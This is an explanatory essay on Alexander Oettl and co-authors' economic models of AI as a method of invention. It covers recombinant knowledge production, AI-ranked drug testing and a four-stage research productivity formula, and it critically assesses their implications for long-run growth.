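# Alexander Oettl on AI as a Method of Invention and Its Effect on Economic Growth

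## Oettl's claim that AI changes how inventions are made

Alexander Oettl is an innovation economist who studies where new ideas come from and how they spread between people, firms and regions. He and two co-authors, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and John McHale of the University of Galway, argue that artificial intelligence matters for economic growth mainly because it changes how people find new knowledge, and less because it does existing work with fewer people. They published their first paper on the subject in 2019 and have continued working on it since.

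Emory University's Goizueta Business School lists Oettl as acting professor of organization and management. He previously spent 17 years at Georgia Tech. He is also a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States. According to Oettl's *Curriculum Vitae*, McHale supervised his master's thesis in 2004 and Agrawal chaired his doctoral committee in 2009. The three wrote together on skilled emigration and star scientists well before they turned to AI, so his own views are hard to separate from theirs. The closest source for his individual views is a talk he gave to the NBER's corporate associates in New York in April 2026, though it also drew on joint work. In that talk, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) said that automating tasks had so far brought modest gains, whereas even a slight acceleration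 of innovation would compound.

### Two routes from AI to growth

A robot that fetches and stacks boxes lets a warehouse handle the same volume with fewer workers, which raises output per worker. If such robots spread to every warehouse over ten years and left the economy producing 2 percent more than it otherwise would, annual growth would be about a fifth of a percentage point higher during those years. Growth would then return to its earlier rate, though the economy would stay 2 percent richer. Any further gain would require someone to invent a better robot.

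The start-up Atomwise was founded on the idea of using a model to rank candidate drugs. It trains neural networks to predict which molecules will act on a biological target, so that chemists can test the promising ones first. The software makes the search for drugs cheaper rather than producing them itself, and whatever the search finds adds to the knowledge that later researchers draw on.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the same distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) treats AI that helps to make goods separately from AI that helps to make ideas. The reason is Paul Romer's insight that ideas differ from every other good economists study, which is the starting point of Jones's *AI and Economic Growth*. Ordinary goods are rival, so if one person is using a laptop, nobody else can. But a thousand laboratories can use the same chemical formula at once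 without wearing it out. A tool that increases the supply of ideas can therefore keep producing benefits in a way that a tool for moving boxes cannot.

Growth economists describe research with a knowledge production function, which relates the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Researchers build on existing ideas, but a larger stock can also make new ideas harder to find, because people tend to find the easy ones first and each researcher masters a smaller share of what is known. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the output. A warehouse robot doesn't change this relation, but an AI model that ranks molecules does, because the same researchers with the same stock of ideas find more. How long the gain lasts depends on how fast the remaining ideas become harder to find, which Oettl and his co-authors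 tried to capture in a formal model in 2019.

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) starts with a researcher who faces far more possible combinations of existing knowledge than anyone could try. The paper contrasts this approach with models in which machines take over tasks that workers already do, which is where most growth economists writing about AI at the time had started. In the model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, for instance, growth is ultimately limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve, however cheap automation makes the rest.

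### Hybrid corn and deep learning

The idea that AI might be a tool for inventing did not start with Oettl. Iain Cockburn of Boston University, Rebecca Henderson of Harvard and Scott Stern of MIT developed it for an NBER conference in September 2017. Oettl and his co-authors wrote their chapter for the same conference, and the two papers appear side by side in the resulting book. Cockburn had also published with Agrawal and Oettl in 2014. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern 2019) combines two older ideas from the economics of innovation.

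One is the general purpose technology, or GPT (unrelated to OpenAI's models). A GPT is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the sectors that adopt it. The electric motor is the standard example, having changed manufacturing, farming, retail and house building. Markets tend to invest too little in such technologies. A sector that finds a better use for motors also creates demand for better motors, which benefit other sectors, but it receives almost nothing in return for those benefits.

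The other idea comes from Zvi Griliches, who published a study of hybrid corn in 1957. Before double-cross hybridization, breeders had concentrated on self-fertilization, which produced increasingly specialized natural varieties. Double-cross hybridization, in which the breeder crosses two hybrids with each other, gave them a procedure for producing new varieties suited to different localities. Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing", and economists now speak of the invention of a method of invention, or IMI. Lenses illustrate the same difference. They were a useful product in spectacles, but their use in microscopes and telescopes made new fields of science possible, which later brought far larger gains.

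A technology can have either property without the other, so Cockburn and colleagues sort tools by both.

| | Narrow range of use | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for one field, such as those behind functional MRI | Deep learning |

Robotics falls short on the vertical axis because robots mostly do end-use work. Automated laboratory equipment speeds up experiments, but researchers still decide which ones to run in the same way as before. Cockburn and colleagues concede some exceptions, such as the space probes on which planetary science depends. Industrial robots repeat programmed tasks in controlled spaces. Robots that sense their surroundings may spread much further, and Cockburn and colleagues allow that these could become a GPT.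 A third branch of AI, symbolic systems, which work through hand-written logical rules, seemed to them to have stalled.

Functional MRI falls short on the other criterion, breadth of use. The algorithms that turn scanner readings into images of brain activity gave neuroscience a new way of working, but they do not help anyone design an engine. The genetically engineered OncoMouse likewise gave biomedical research a new way of working but was not used outside that field.

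Deep learning qualifies on both counts because it changes how researchers work and applies to many fields. A neural network compares its outputs with known cases and adjusts its internal weights to narrow the gap, and by the early 2010s such networks kept improving as researchers fed them more data. They produce classifications or predictions, and most fields of research have steps that require these, often the slow ones. A conventional statistical program follows fixed instructions and works best on small, tidy datasets, whereas a researcher with a deep network can start from a large, messy pool of data and look for whatever predicts the outcome. This approach works for genomes as well as for materials.

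They presented this as a conjecture, which it was at the time. Atomwise, also their leading example, had not yet brought a drug to market. They also saw that prediction alone would not be enough. They suggest that a network trained on X-ray diffraction data might find the double helix of DNA quickly and at almost no cost, but that it would probably take a person with a wide knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggests a mechanism of heredity. Oettl makes a similar argument in his 2026 talk, saying that AI extends the reach of people who exercise judgment but does not fully replace that judgment, at least for now.

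### What the papers and patents show

Cockburn and colleagues counted publications and patents to see whether deep learning was spreading like a GPT. From the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, they collected 95,840 works on AI dated 1990 to 2015 and sorted them by keyword. Learning made up 61 percent, robotics 22 percent and symbolic systems 12 percent, with a small remainder in AI generally. They also gathered 13,615 American patents granted between 1990 and 2014. Robotics made up about 40 percent of these, and learning and symbolic systems a little under 30 percent each.

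Around 2009, the number of AI papers in other fields' journals began to rise sharply, while the number in computer science journals stagnated. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI papers appeared outside computer science. Papers on learning account for most of the rise. Over seven years, their number in applied fields more than doubled, to just under half of all AI publications. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, learning papers increased from 231 to 516 in medicine, from 258 to 600 in biology and from 271 to 970 in neurology, but stayed flat in mathematics. Most of the early surge came from outside the United States, because American researchers had dropped the subject and only caught up around 2013.

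The evidence from patents is weaker. Robotics kept its lead through the end of the period, and learning patents began to accelerate only in the last few years, perhaps because patents take time to examine.

The publication counts are good evidence that deep learning was becoming general, but weaker evidence that it is a method of invention. A paper in a medical journal that uses a neural network may report a new finding about disease, or it may report a quicker way to read scans in a clinic, which is a production tool. The counts also don't measure whether researchers found more per year of work, or whether users' discoveries fed back into better networks. Cockburn and colleagues themselves thought it was too early to look for that feedback.

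The keywords are also a problem. The list for robotics includes "computer vision", and the list for symbolic systems includes "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition", although deep learning had its most famous successes in recognizing images and soon took over work on language. The count therefore probably puts some deep learning papers in the wrong category. Papers that straddled the fields were dropped from the sample. The learning category also includes "decision-making" and "crowdsourcing and human computation", which have little to do with neural networks. These problems make the shares imprecise, but the rise after 2009 is large enough that I would not expect better keywords to erase it.

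The policy half of the chapter is about data. Anyone can use the basic algorithms, but one firm may own the data they learn from. If more data makes for better predictions, a firm that gathers it early can stay ahead for years without a patent, which gives firms a reason to race. Cockburn and colleagues expect rivals to duplicate each other's efforts to build up the same data, and the winner to then shut out newcomers. They think it would be worse still if each sector's data were split among private owners, as they expect, because researchers there would invent less and contribute fewer improvements to deep learning. They ask for rules that encourage sharing and openness. They had not yet seen this harm in autonomous vehicles, where more than twenty firms were doing serious research and none had a decisive lead, but they took the number of firms as a sign that firms expected market power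 later.

In a comment on the chapter by Cockburn and colleagues in the same book, University of Toronto economist Matthew Mitchell questioned the chapter's premise. Machine learning finds what has worked and exploits it, which may make it as good for imitation as for innovation. This matters for policy because cheaper innovation usually weakens the case for strong patents and copyrights, while cheaper imitation strengthens it.

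### The general purpose meta-technology

Oettl and his co-authors reach nearly the same concept from growth theory. Romer uses the term "meta-idea" for an idea that supports the production and spread of other ideas, and his examples are institutions such as patents, agricultural extension stations and peer review of research grants. Oettl and his co-authors narrow this to meta-technologies, which are instruments or algorithms that embody an idea about how to discover things. They note that such tools, which include microscopes and X-ray crystallography, are not new. They call a technology that is both a meta-technology and a general purpose technology (GPT) a general purpose meta-technology, or GPMT. Deep learning is a GPMT because it has a range of applications in research, while functional MRI, an example they take from Cockburn and colleagues, is too narrow in its use to qualify.

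The GPMT and the general purpose IMI are the same concept for most purposes, including the analysis of AI, but they differ in edge cases such as the university. Cockburn and colleagues, following the historian Joel Mokyr, count the university as an invention of a method of invention because it changed how people organize research. Oettl and his co-authors would class it as a meta-idea rather than a meta-technology because it is not a piece of technology.

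The larger difference is in what each team did with the concept. Cockburn and colleagues supplied the argument, the history and the data, and also discussed patents, competition and the ownership of datasets. Without a model of growth, they could say that a general purpose IMI would matter a great deal, but not how or for how long. Agrawal and colleagues supplied a model, which they describe as "a suggested formalization" of the other team's idea, but did no empirical tests. Their model has no variable for who owns the data, which was Cockburn and colleagues' chief worry.

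Oettl has not made a stronger claim since. On a 2026 slide, he wrote that AI "is not just a GPT" but a technology for producing new technologies. He put the names of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern under the label GPMT, a term from his own chapter. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg anticipated both teams in 1998, when he described chemical engineering as a purer or "higher order" GPT because it supplied methods for generating new technologies in one industry after another.

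### A test on Spanish manufacturers

If AI is a method of invention, firms that use it should get more out of their research and so want to do more of it. Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026; first circulated as a discussion paper in October 2025) looked for this effect in a long-running survey of Spanish manufacturers, in *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*. In the survey, 1,015 firms answered questions about AI for both 2018 and 2022. A firm counted as a user if it had adopted, even at an early stage, at least one of four technologies: automatically guided vehicles, machine learning or big data, computer vision, or natural language processing. They compared what 2018 users and non-users spent on innovation in 2022, allowing for size, industry, region, foreign ownership, the share of graduates on the staff and links with universities.

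Among firms that used AI in 2018, 46 percent spent money on research and development four years later, compared with 24 percent of other firms. With the controls, the gap shrinks to about 10 percentage points but remains statistically significant. AI users also spent more on in-house research and on new equipment for improving their products. Arenas Díaz and colleagues found no clear difference in spending on research bought from outside. The pattern comes mostly from firms above the median size of 72 employees. In high-tech industries, AI use is associated with more spending on research, including research bought from outside, while in low-tech industries it is associated with more spending on equipment. The authors conclude that AI acts as a method of invention, but that it deepens firms' existing work more than it leads them to explore new areas. They also say their data do not allow causal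 inference.

That caution deserves more weight than the conclusion. Only 10 of the firms took up AI between 2018 and 2022, and 7 stopped using it, so nearly the same firms used AI in both years and the four-year lag does little to establish what came first. The regression also omits each firm's research spending in 2018. Firms that already did a lot of research may have been the ones that tried AI.

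A more serious difficulty for Oettl's argument is that the survey asked firms about technologies they used to produce, market or distribute their products, not about those they used in research. One of the four technologies, the guided vehicle, is close to an example that Cockburn and colleagues gave of a tool that is *not* a method of invention. The Spanish data therefore mostly relate the use of AI in making and selling goods to spending on research. That spending is also an input. A firm that spends more on research after adopting AI may be getting more ideas for each euro or paying more for the same number of ideas, and its research budget would look the same either way.

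## The 2019 model of combining ideas and what it implies for growth

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* starts from a puzzle. If new ideas come from combining old ones, inventors should never run short of material. Jones (2004) notes in *Growth and Ideas* that just twenty steps in assembling a computer chip can be ordered in about 10^18 ways, and that someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Each discovery also adds to the stock of ideas to combine, so the number of possible combinations grows faster and faster.

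Measured growth has instead slowed. Agrawal and colleagues cite Robert Gordon's estimates that American total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined, grew by 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.57 percent between 1970 and 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03 percent during the information technology boom, then fell to 0.40 percent between 2004 and 2014. Recent years look somewhat better. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows growth of 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, though this series covers private firms outside farming and so is not quite comparable with Gordon's.

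Part of the explanation is that most combinations are worthless. When Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked how many of the combinations were like "chicken ice cream". Sorting the good from the bad takes work, and that work is central to Martin Weitzman's theory of recombinant growth, which is growth from combining existing ideas into new ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plants to breed new varieties. He concluded that because potential ideas are abundant, the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn them into usable ones.

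In Weitzman's model, there are so many possible combinations of ideas that their number hardly affects the growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a model in which the number matters, because they think AI's promise lies in searching large spaces. They also wanted the model to fit into standard growth theory, which had mostly left out Weitzman's work.

### The standard function

The standard knowledge production function, which Romer introduced in 1990 and Charles Jones modified in 1995, does not mention combinations:

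new ideas per year = B × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and B is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries mostly help researchers and negative if they mostly make new ideas harder to find.

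Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, B × L^λ / A^(1−φ). As long as φ is below 1, growth in the stock of ideas lowers this rate and growth in the number of researchers raises it. The two effects balance when ideas grow at λn/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate, which in the long run is also the growth rate of the number of researchers. With n at 1 percent, λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, ideas and income per person both grow at 2 percent a year. Long-run growth falls to zero if the population stops growing.

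The history of computer chips shows why economists keep φ below 1. For about fifty years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that by the end of that period, maintaining this rate took 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s.

### From ideas to combinations

Agrawal and colleagues keep the rest of Jones's model and replace this function. Each researcher can now reach only A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. If A is 100 and φ is 0.5, she can reach 10 ideas. If the stock grows to 10,000, she can reach 100, but her share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. The ideas she can reach include those she can look up as well as those she already knows, so a better search engine extends her reach.

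She can include or leave out each of her 10 ideas, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. (This total includes single ideas and the empty set, which matter less and less as the stock grows.) With 20 ideas there are over a million. A further formula converts these combinations into discoveries:

discoveries per researcher = B × [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

The new parameter θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can search a huge space of combinations. B again stands for general productivity, although the paper writes it as β. With B set to 1, the researcher who has 1,024 combinations makes 62 discoveries if θ is 0.5 and 10 if θ is 0.1. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches B × ln(2) × A^φ, which is about 6.9 for this researcher. Multiplying one researcher's discoveries by L^λ gives the total for the economy.

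That limiting case has the same form as the Romer/Jones function, and Agrawal and colleagues explain why with an image from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. A researcher starts from a combination that already works and adds or removes one idea at a time. With 10 ideas, she has 10 neighboring combinations to try out of 1,024, so the number she can search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas she knows. A higher θ means she can search combinations further from her starting point. Agrawal and colleagues expect deep learning to help most on "rugged" landscapes, where the value of including one idea depends on which others are present.

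θ depends on the power of the search tools, the number of useful combinations that exist in nature, and the path that research has taken, since some paths lead to dead ends. Under the formula, discoveries rise with θ whenever there is more than one combination to search. Agrawal and colleagues also require A to exceed a certain size to ensure this, but the condition is unnecessary. With θ at 0.1 and φ at 0.5, the required minimum is about 208, yet discoveries still rise with θ in the example above, where A is 100.

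An extension of the model lets researchers work in teams. If two people each know 10 ideas, with no overlap, they have 20 between them and so more than a million combinations. If θ is zero, the pair finds exactly as many new ideas as the two would have found separately. If θ is 0.1, they find 30 together but only 20 apart, so better tools for collaborating and better tools for searching reinforce each other. Organizers can build teams only from people they already have a relationship with. With 50 researchers, raising the chance of each such relationship from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the average team size from about 4.5 to 8.3. Further parameters allow for overlapping knowledge within a team and duplicated discoveries between teams. Oddly, the number of teams depends only on the chance of a relationship. If that chance is 0.1, there are 11 teams whether the economy has 50 researchers or 5 million.

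### Three ways AI could raise growth

AI can enter the model through φ, B or θ, but only a rise in φ raises growth permanently. Agrawal and colleagues associate φ with tools for finding existing knowledge, such as Google or BenchSci, whose software extracts results on antibodies and other laboratory compounds from millions of papers. In the example above, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the long-run growth rate from 2 to 4 percent.

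This result depends on a tool raising the exponent φ, which is demanding because the tool has to keep improving as knowledge grows. Moving φ from 0.5 to 0.75 means that a researcher can reach about 3 times as many ideas as before when A is 100, 10 times as many when A is 10,000, and 32 times as many when A is a million. A search engine that doubled every researcher's reach once and for all would leave φ unchanged and, with θ at zero, would have the same effect as doubling B. Agrawal and colleagues say that search tools should raise φ but do not explain why the effect would take this form.

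A higher B speeds growth only during the transition to the steady state, but the transition can be long. Suppose the economy is growing at 2 percent, with φ at 0.5, λ at 1, θ at zero and population growth of 1 percent, and a new technology doubles B. If the share of people working in research stays the same, growth in ideas jumps to 4 percent. It is still 3 percent after 40 years and nearly 2.5 percent after a century. The stock of ideas eventually becomes four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Much of actual growth may also come from transitions. Jones estimates that population growth, the only long-run source of growth in his framework, accounts for about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can go on forever.

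Agrawal and colleagues find θ the most interesting of the three, and it is the one that tools like Atomwise affect. Deep Genomics, a company that uses deep learning to predict what happens in a cell when its DNA changes, is another example. If a new AI technology raises θ from zero to 0.1 when A is 100, discoveries go from 6.9 to 10 and growth in ideas rises from 2 percent to about 2.9 percent. They assume that θ falls as A grows, so the effect then fades. More ideas make the search space larger and more complex, and in their account any search technology eventually fails as a result.

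They do not spell out what happens next. If the old function fully returns, the economy has more ideas than it would have had without AI but no better means of finding new ones. Further growth is harder than on the old path, so the growth rate drops below 2 percent until the stock of ideas is no larger than it would have been without AI. People would be richer in the meantime, possibly for generations. But unlike a higher B, a temporary rise in θ leaves no permanent gain, not even a one-off gain like that from a warehouse robot.

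It is also unclear why complexity should make discovery tools ineffective while the burden of knowledge doesn't weaken search tools. The number of scientific publications grows by an estimated 8 to 9 percent a year, which makes the relevant ones harder to find. If search tools also became less effective over time, the gain in φ would be temporary too, and AI would have no effect on long-run growth in this model.

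### The assumption that prevents an explosion

Keeping θ at 0.1 shows the reason for letting it fall to zero. The table gives the growth rate of ideas, up to a constant multiple, with φ at 0.5 and constant research effort.

| Stock of ideas (A) | Ideas each researcher can reach | Growth if θ = 0 | Growth if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.007 | 1.02 |
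| 40,000 | 200 | 0.003 | 262 |

If θ is zero, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers rises. If θ is 0.1, growth slows until A is about 530, then rises without limit. A smaller θ only delays this turn, which comes when A is about 53,000 if θ is 0.01. An economy on such a path could therefore slow for a long time before growth accelerated, so the slowdown in Gordon's figures does not by itself rule out such a path.

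Agrawal and colleagues exclude this case because unlimited growth rates would mean "the breakdown of any reasonable growth model" and of any actual economy. That is a sensible reason to exclude it, but the exclusion means their model cannot test whether AI could make growth explode.

The paper's assumption that θ approaches zero as the stock of ideas, A, grows is also slightly too weak to give the Romer/Jones function, because the formula depends on θ multiplied by A^φ. Suppose that φ is 0.5 and that θ falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of A. Then θ approaches zero as required, falling from 0.1 to 0.01 as A rises from 10,000 to 100 million. But θ times A^φ rises from 10 to 100 over the same range, and growth still explodes. To get the Romer/Jones function, the power to search (θ) has to fall faster than researchers' reach (A^φ) expands.

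Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) are more explicit about this choice in *AI in Science*. They call explosive growth "trivial to produce" in models of combinatorial search and consider only changes in a steady growth rate, to discipline the model. They add that even a rise from 2 to 4 percent would be transformational, given how hard small improvements in long-run growth have been to achieve.

Charles Jones later showed how an explosively growing number of combinations can produce steady economic growth, without assuming that the power to search them fades. In his *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), every combination of ingredients is a recipe with a randomly drawn productivity, and people use only the best recipe found so far. If outstanding recipes are rare enough, as they are under a bell curve, trying twice as many improves the best one only a little. In the simplest case, the productivity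 of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number tried. N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. So if the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year and researchers try all the recipes they make, productivity also grows by 2 percent a year.

The same logarithm appears in the 2019 function when θ is zero, but Jones derives it from how rare good ideas are rather than from a failure of search. If very good recipes were more common, as under the Pareto distribution that economists often use for city sizes and wealth, the same number of trials would make productivity explode. Jones offers some indirect evidence that they are rarer than that. His model implies that the yearly flow of useful new ideas must keep rising to sustain steady growth, whereas an earlier model with a Pareto distribution implies a constant flow. Patents and academic publications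 have risen substantially.

### Comparing the model with data

Agrawal and colleagues estimate nothing from data. Their charts use illustrative values, such as 100 ideas and 50 researchers, to show which way the curves bend. Estimating θ would require a way of counting ideas, and the model's results depend heavily on how they are counted. Dividing each of the 100 ideas in the example into four smaller ones would add no new knowledge, but it would raise a researcher's reach from 10 ideas to 20 and her possible combinations from 1,024 to more than a million.

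A rough estimate of φ exists, but it is outside the range the 2019 model allows. Jones finds that American productivity and research effort since the 1930s fit a φ of about −2 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work. He measures ideas by TFP, while in the 2019 model ideas raise only the productivity of labor. Converting his figure, on the usual assumption that labor accounts for two-thirds of output, gives about −1. In the 2019 model φ describes access to knowledge and cannot be negative, because that would mean researchers can reach fewer ideas in total as the stock grows. Jones's φ also includes the effect of easy ideas running out. Agrawal and colleagues move that effect to θ, which cannot go below zero, and even at zero each researcher finds more new ideas per year as the stock grows.

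The model's most optimistic result depends on the size of φ. If φ is −1, population growth of 1 percent supports long-run growth of only 0.5 percent a year. Increasing φ by 0.25, the same change that took growth from 2 to 4 percent in the earlier example, would raise growth from 0.5 to about 0.57 percent.

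## The stages of research that AI speeds up and those that hold it back

The 2019 model treats discovery as a single step, in which researchers search among combinations of ideas for ones that work. But finding a drug takes many steps, and AI helps with some much more than others. In three later papers, Oettl and his co-authors break research into steps to see how much a gain at one step improves the end result.

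They also changed what the researchers in their models search through. They now think combining ideas would suit an AI close to human-like general intelligence, while the AI that laboratories used in 2023 mostly searched fixed sets of designs, such as molecules or amino-acid sequences.

### Ranking candidates before testing them

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023; final version 2024) models a firm looking for a molecule that binds to a protein. A predictive model, which could be a neural network, a theory or a chemist's intuition, gives each candidate a probability of success. The firm tests candidates from most to least promising, and stops when one works or when the next is too unlikely to justify the cost of a test.

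Suppose a drug is worth $100 million and a test costs $5 million, so a candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 5 percent. Ranked by intuition, the best three candidates have chances of 20, 15 and 10 percent, and the rest are below 5 percent. An AI model separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply, and its best four have chances of 50, 20, 10 and 8 percent.

| | Intuition | AI model |
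|---|---|---|
| Most tests the firm would run | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of finding a drug | 39% | 67% |
| Average number of tests | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Expected profit | $26 million | $56 million |

With AI the list is longer, but the average search is shorter because the first test succeeds half the time. Agrawal and colleagues call this "better, faster, cheaper" innovation. They prove that it occurs if the firm's maximum number of tests stays the same and the firm is more likely than before to have found a drug by each place on the list.

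The second condition matters because a firm with a better model may choose to give up sooner. Suppose the AI gives the best candidate a 36 percent chance and all the others 4 percent. The firm then runs one test and stops. Its expected profit rises from $26 million to $31 million, but its chance of finding a drug falls from 39 to 36 percent. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this case in their equations but say little about it. The case is awkward for their larger argument, since growth depends on how many discoveries firms make, not on how profitable the search is.

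The speed of testing also affects how firms search. If tests take years, a firm may run them all at once. In the example with intuition, this always costs $15 million, while testing one at a time costs $12.4 million on average, so testing everything at once lowers expected profit by about $2.6 million. But if each round takes so long that money at the end of it is worth a quarter less, testing everything at once becomes slightly more profitable.

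Research can therefore settle into a pattern of either slow tests run in parallel or fast tests run in sequence. Fast sequential testing also lets researchers use each result to improve the predictive model before the next test. The extreme case is a "self-driving" laboratory, where an AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In April 2023, the Canadian government awarded one of the country's largest federal research grants for work on such laboratories. Agrawal and colleagues think a field could get stuck with slow parallel testing even if fast sequential testing were better for society, because switching means reorganizing the whole process.

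### When better prediction means fewer tests

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) show in *Superhuman Science* that better predictions do not always create more work for laboratories. The effect depends on what the firm is looking for.

If different versions of a drug suit different patients, each success may be worth $100 million on its own. The firm then tests everything with at least a 5 percent chance of success, so the AI model in the example raises the number of tests from three to four.

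Now suppose one success is enough and all the tests have to start together. The third candidate then matters only if the first two fail. When the firm chooses candidates by intuition, the first two both fail 68 percent of the time, so a third test with a 10 percent chance of success is worth $6.8 million, more than it costs. With the AI model, they both fail only 40 percent of the time. The third test is then worth $4 million, less than it costs, so the firm runs two tests instead of three. The chance of finding a drug still rises, from 39 to 60 percent.

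For some kinds of search, better AI reduces the need for tests. This qualifies the 2023 paper's hopeful description of a "flywheel" in which better AI leads to more investment in testing, and more testing leads to more investment in AI.

Expensive tests can also shrink the gain from AI. Where every success is valuable, the AI model in the example adds $38 million to expected profit when a test costs $5 million. When a test costs $25 million, the model adds only $25 million, because only one of its candidates is still worth testing. But expensive tests can increase the gain where AI lets a firm run fewer of them, because each test avoided saves more money.

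Inaccurate screening has a similar effect to high costs. Suppose a $1 million screen comes before the $5 million test. If the screen misjudges 10 percent of good candidates and 10 percent of bad ones, it pays to screen anything with at least a 1.7 percent chance of success. If it misjudges 30 percent of each, the threshold rises to 3.7 percent and fewer candidates enter the pipeline. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually ease such problems, for example by predicting toxicity early enough to drop a drug before the expensive stages.

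### Four stages in one formula

The 2026 chapter *AI in Science* extends the analysis back to the choice of what to work on. Agrawal and colleagues define scientific productivity, ω (omega), as the growth rate of the stock of ideas per scientist, and write it as a product of four terms:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

The terms stand for productivity in generating questions, ideas and designs, and in testing. One drug shows what each of them measures, with invented numbers:

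- **Question (α).** A protein malfunctions, and no known molecule binds to it. The chance that a team comes up with such a question in a given year is α, say one in two.
- **Idea (β).** The team combines existing knowledge to decide which family of molecules to search and what would count as success. Its chance of finding a good enough idea is β times A, the stock of existing ideas. Say this comes to one in five.
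- **Design (γ).** A generative AI model proposes specific molecules. Each has a chance γ of passing its test, say one in 100.
- **Testing (δ).** Each scientist can run δ tests a year, say ten.

The team reaches a workable idea once every ten years on average. It then needs about 100 tests, so it employs ten scientists to run them within the year. That makes one drug per hundred scientist-years, the product of the four numbers.

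If a better AI model doubles γ to one in 50, the team still produces a drug every ten years but needs only five scientists instead of ten, so output per scientist doubles. The other five scientists would add to the number of drugs only if they formed a new team as good at finding questions and ideas as the old one.

In this version, the growth rate of ideas is ω times the number of scientists, so a lasting rise in ω raises growth permanently, whereas in the 2019 model a general rise in research productivity speeds growth only temporarily. Agrawal and colleagues say they made strong assumptions to get this simple form. They also cite evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that ω has been falling in many fields, so AI might only slow the decline.

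The formula also implies larger gains from AI than the surrounding text suggests. Agrawal and colleagues warn that slow stages such as experiments and clinical trials may keep overall gains small for a long time. But the formula multiplies its terms, so doubling γ doubles ω whether a scientist runs a thousand tests a year or one. Slow testing lowers output but not the percentage gain from better designs. This is because better designs reduce the number of tests, and in the formula only the number of tests determines the size of the team, since questions and ideas take none of the scientists' time.

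That is reasonable for screening molecules, where most tests are failures that a better model could avoid. It doesn't work for a stage that every successful drug must pass through. Suppose a project takes a year, with three months for each of the four stages. If AI makes design instant, the project takes nine months, and the same people complete only a third more projects. If AI doubles the speed of design, they complete about 14 percent more.

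Clinical trials are one of the stages that hold research back. A molecule that binds well in the laboratory must still go through animal studies and three phases of human trials, and a better model for designing molecules does not make patients respond any sooner. Agrawal and colleagues expect that regulation and clinical testing may hold medicine back at the testing stage, although their formula cannot show how this would limit the gain from better designs.

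### The assumption about human judgment

The chapter treats AI as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for them. This view depends on the role of judgment, which Agrawal and colleagues define as the ability to discern and evaluate the practical and moral significance of actual and possible states of the world. They assume that effective judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire human-level judgment.

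They see a need for judgment at every stage. In one study they describe, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan wanted to know which features of a defendant's face affect a judge's decision on pre-trial detention. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release look more likely, but people had to compare the pairs and name what had changed. They noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller.

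Another example is metal-organic frameworks, porous materials whose inventors won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Richard Robson came up with the idea by analogy with the structure of diamond, and it opened up a vast range of possible designs. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech later trained a model on 40 million simulations to find frameworks that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the model's candidates would bind the gas well enough. One of the researchers replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

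Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the assumption. Agrawal and colleagues say that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, has solved competition-level problems and produced proofs that software can verify. But they wrote in March 2026 that a mathematician must still be the "primary architect" and supply "the high-level intuition" that guides the AI. One reason they give is that language models interpolate from existing patterns and lack a true model of the world, so a person has to check that a proposed strategy is sound.

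That reason is weaker in mathematics than elsewhere, because software can easily check a formal proof. An AI can try many strategies and discard the ones that fail, while a chemist with a new theory has no such check. The chapter's case for human judgment is stronger when it comes to choosing which conjectures are worth proving.

For support, Agrawal and colleagues cite a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that AI systems could not yet invent scientific hypotheses in this way.

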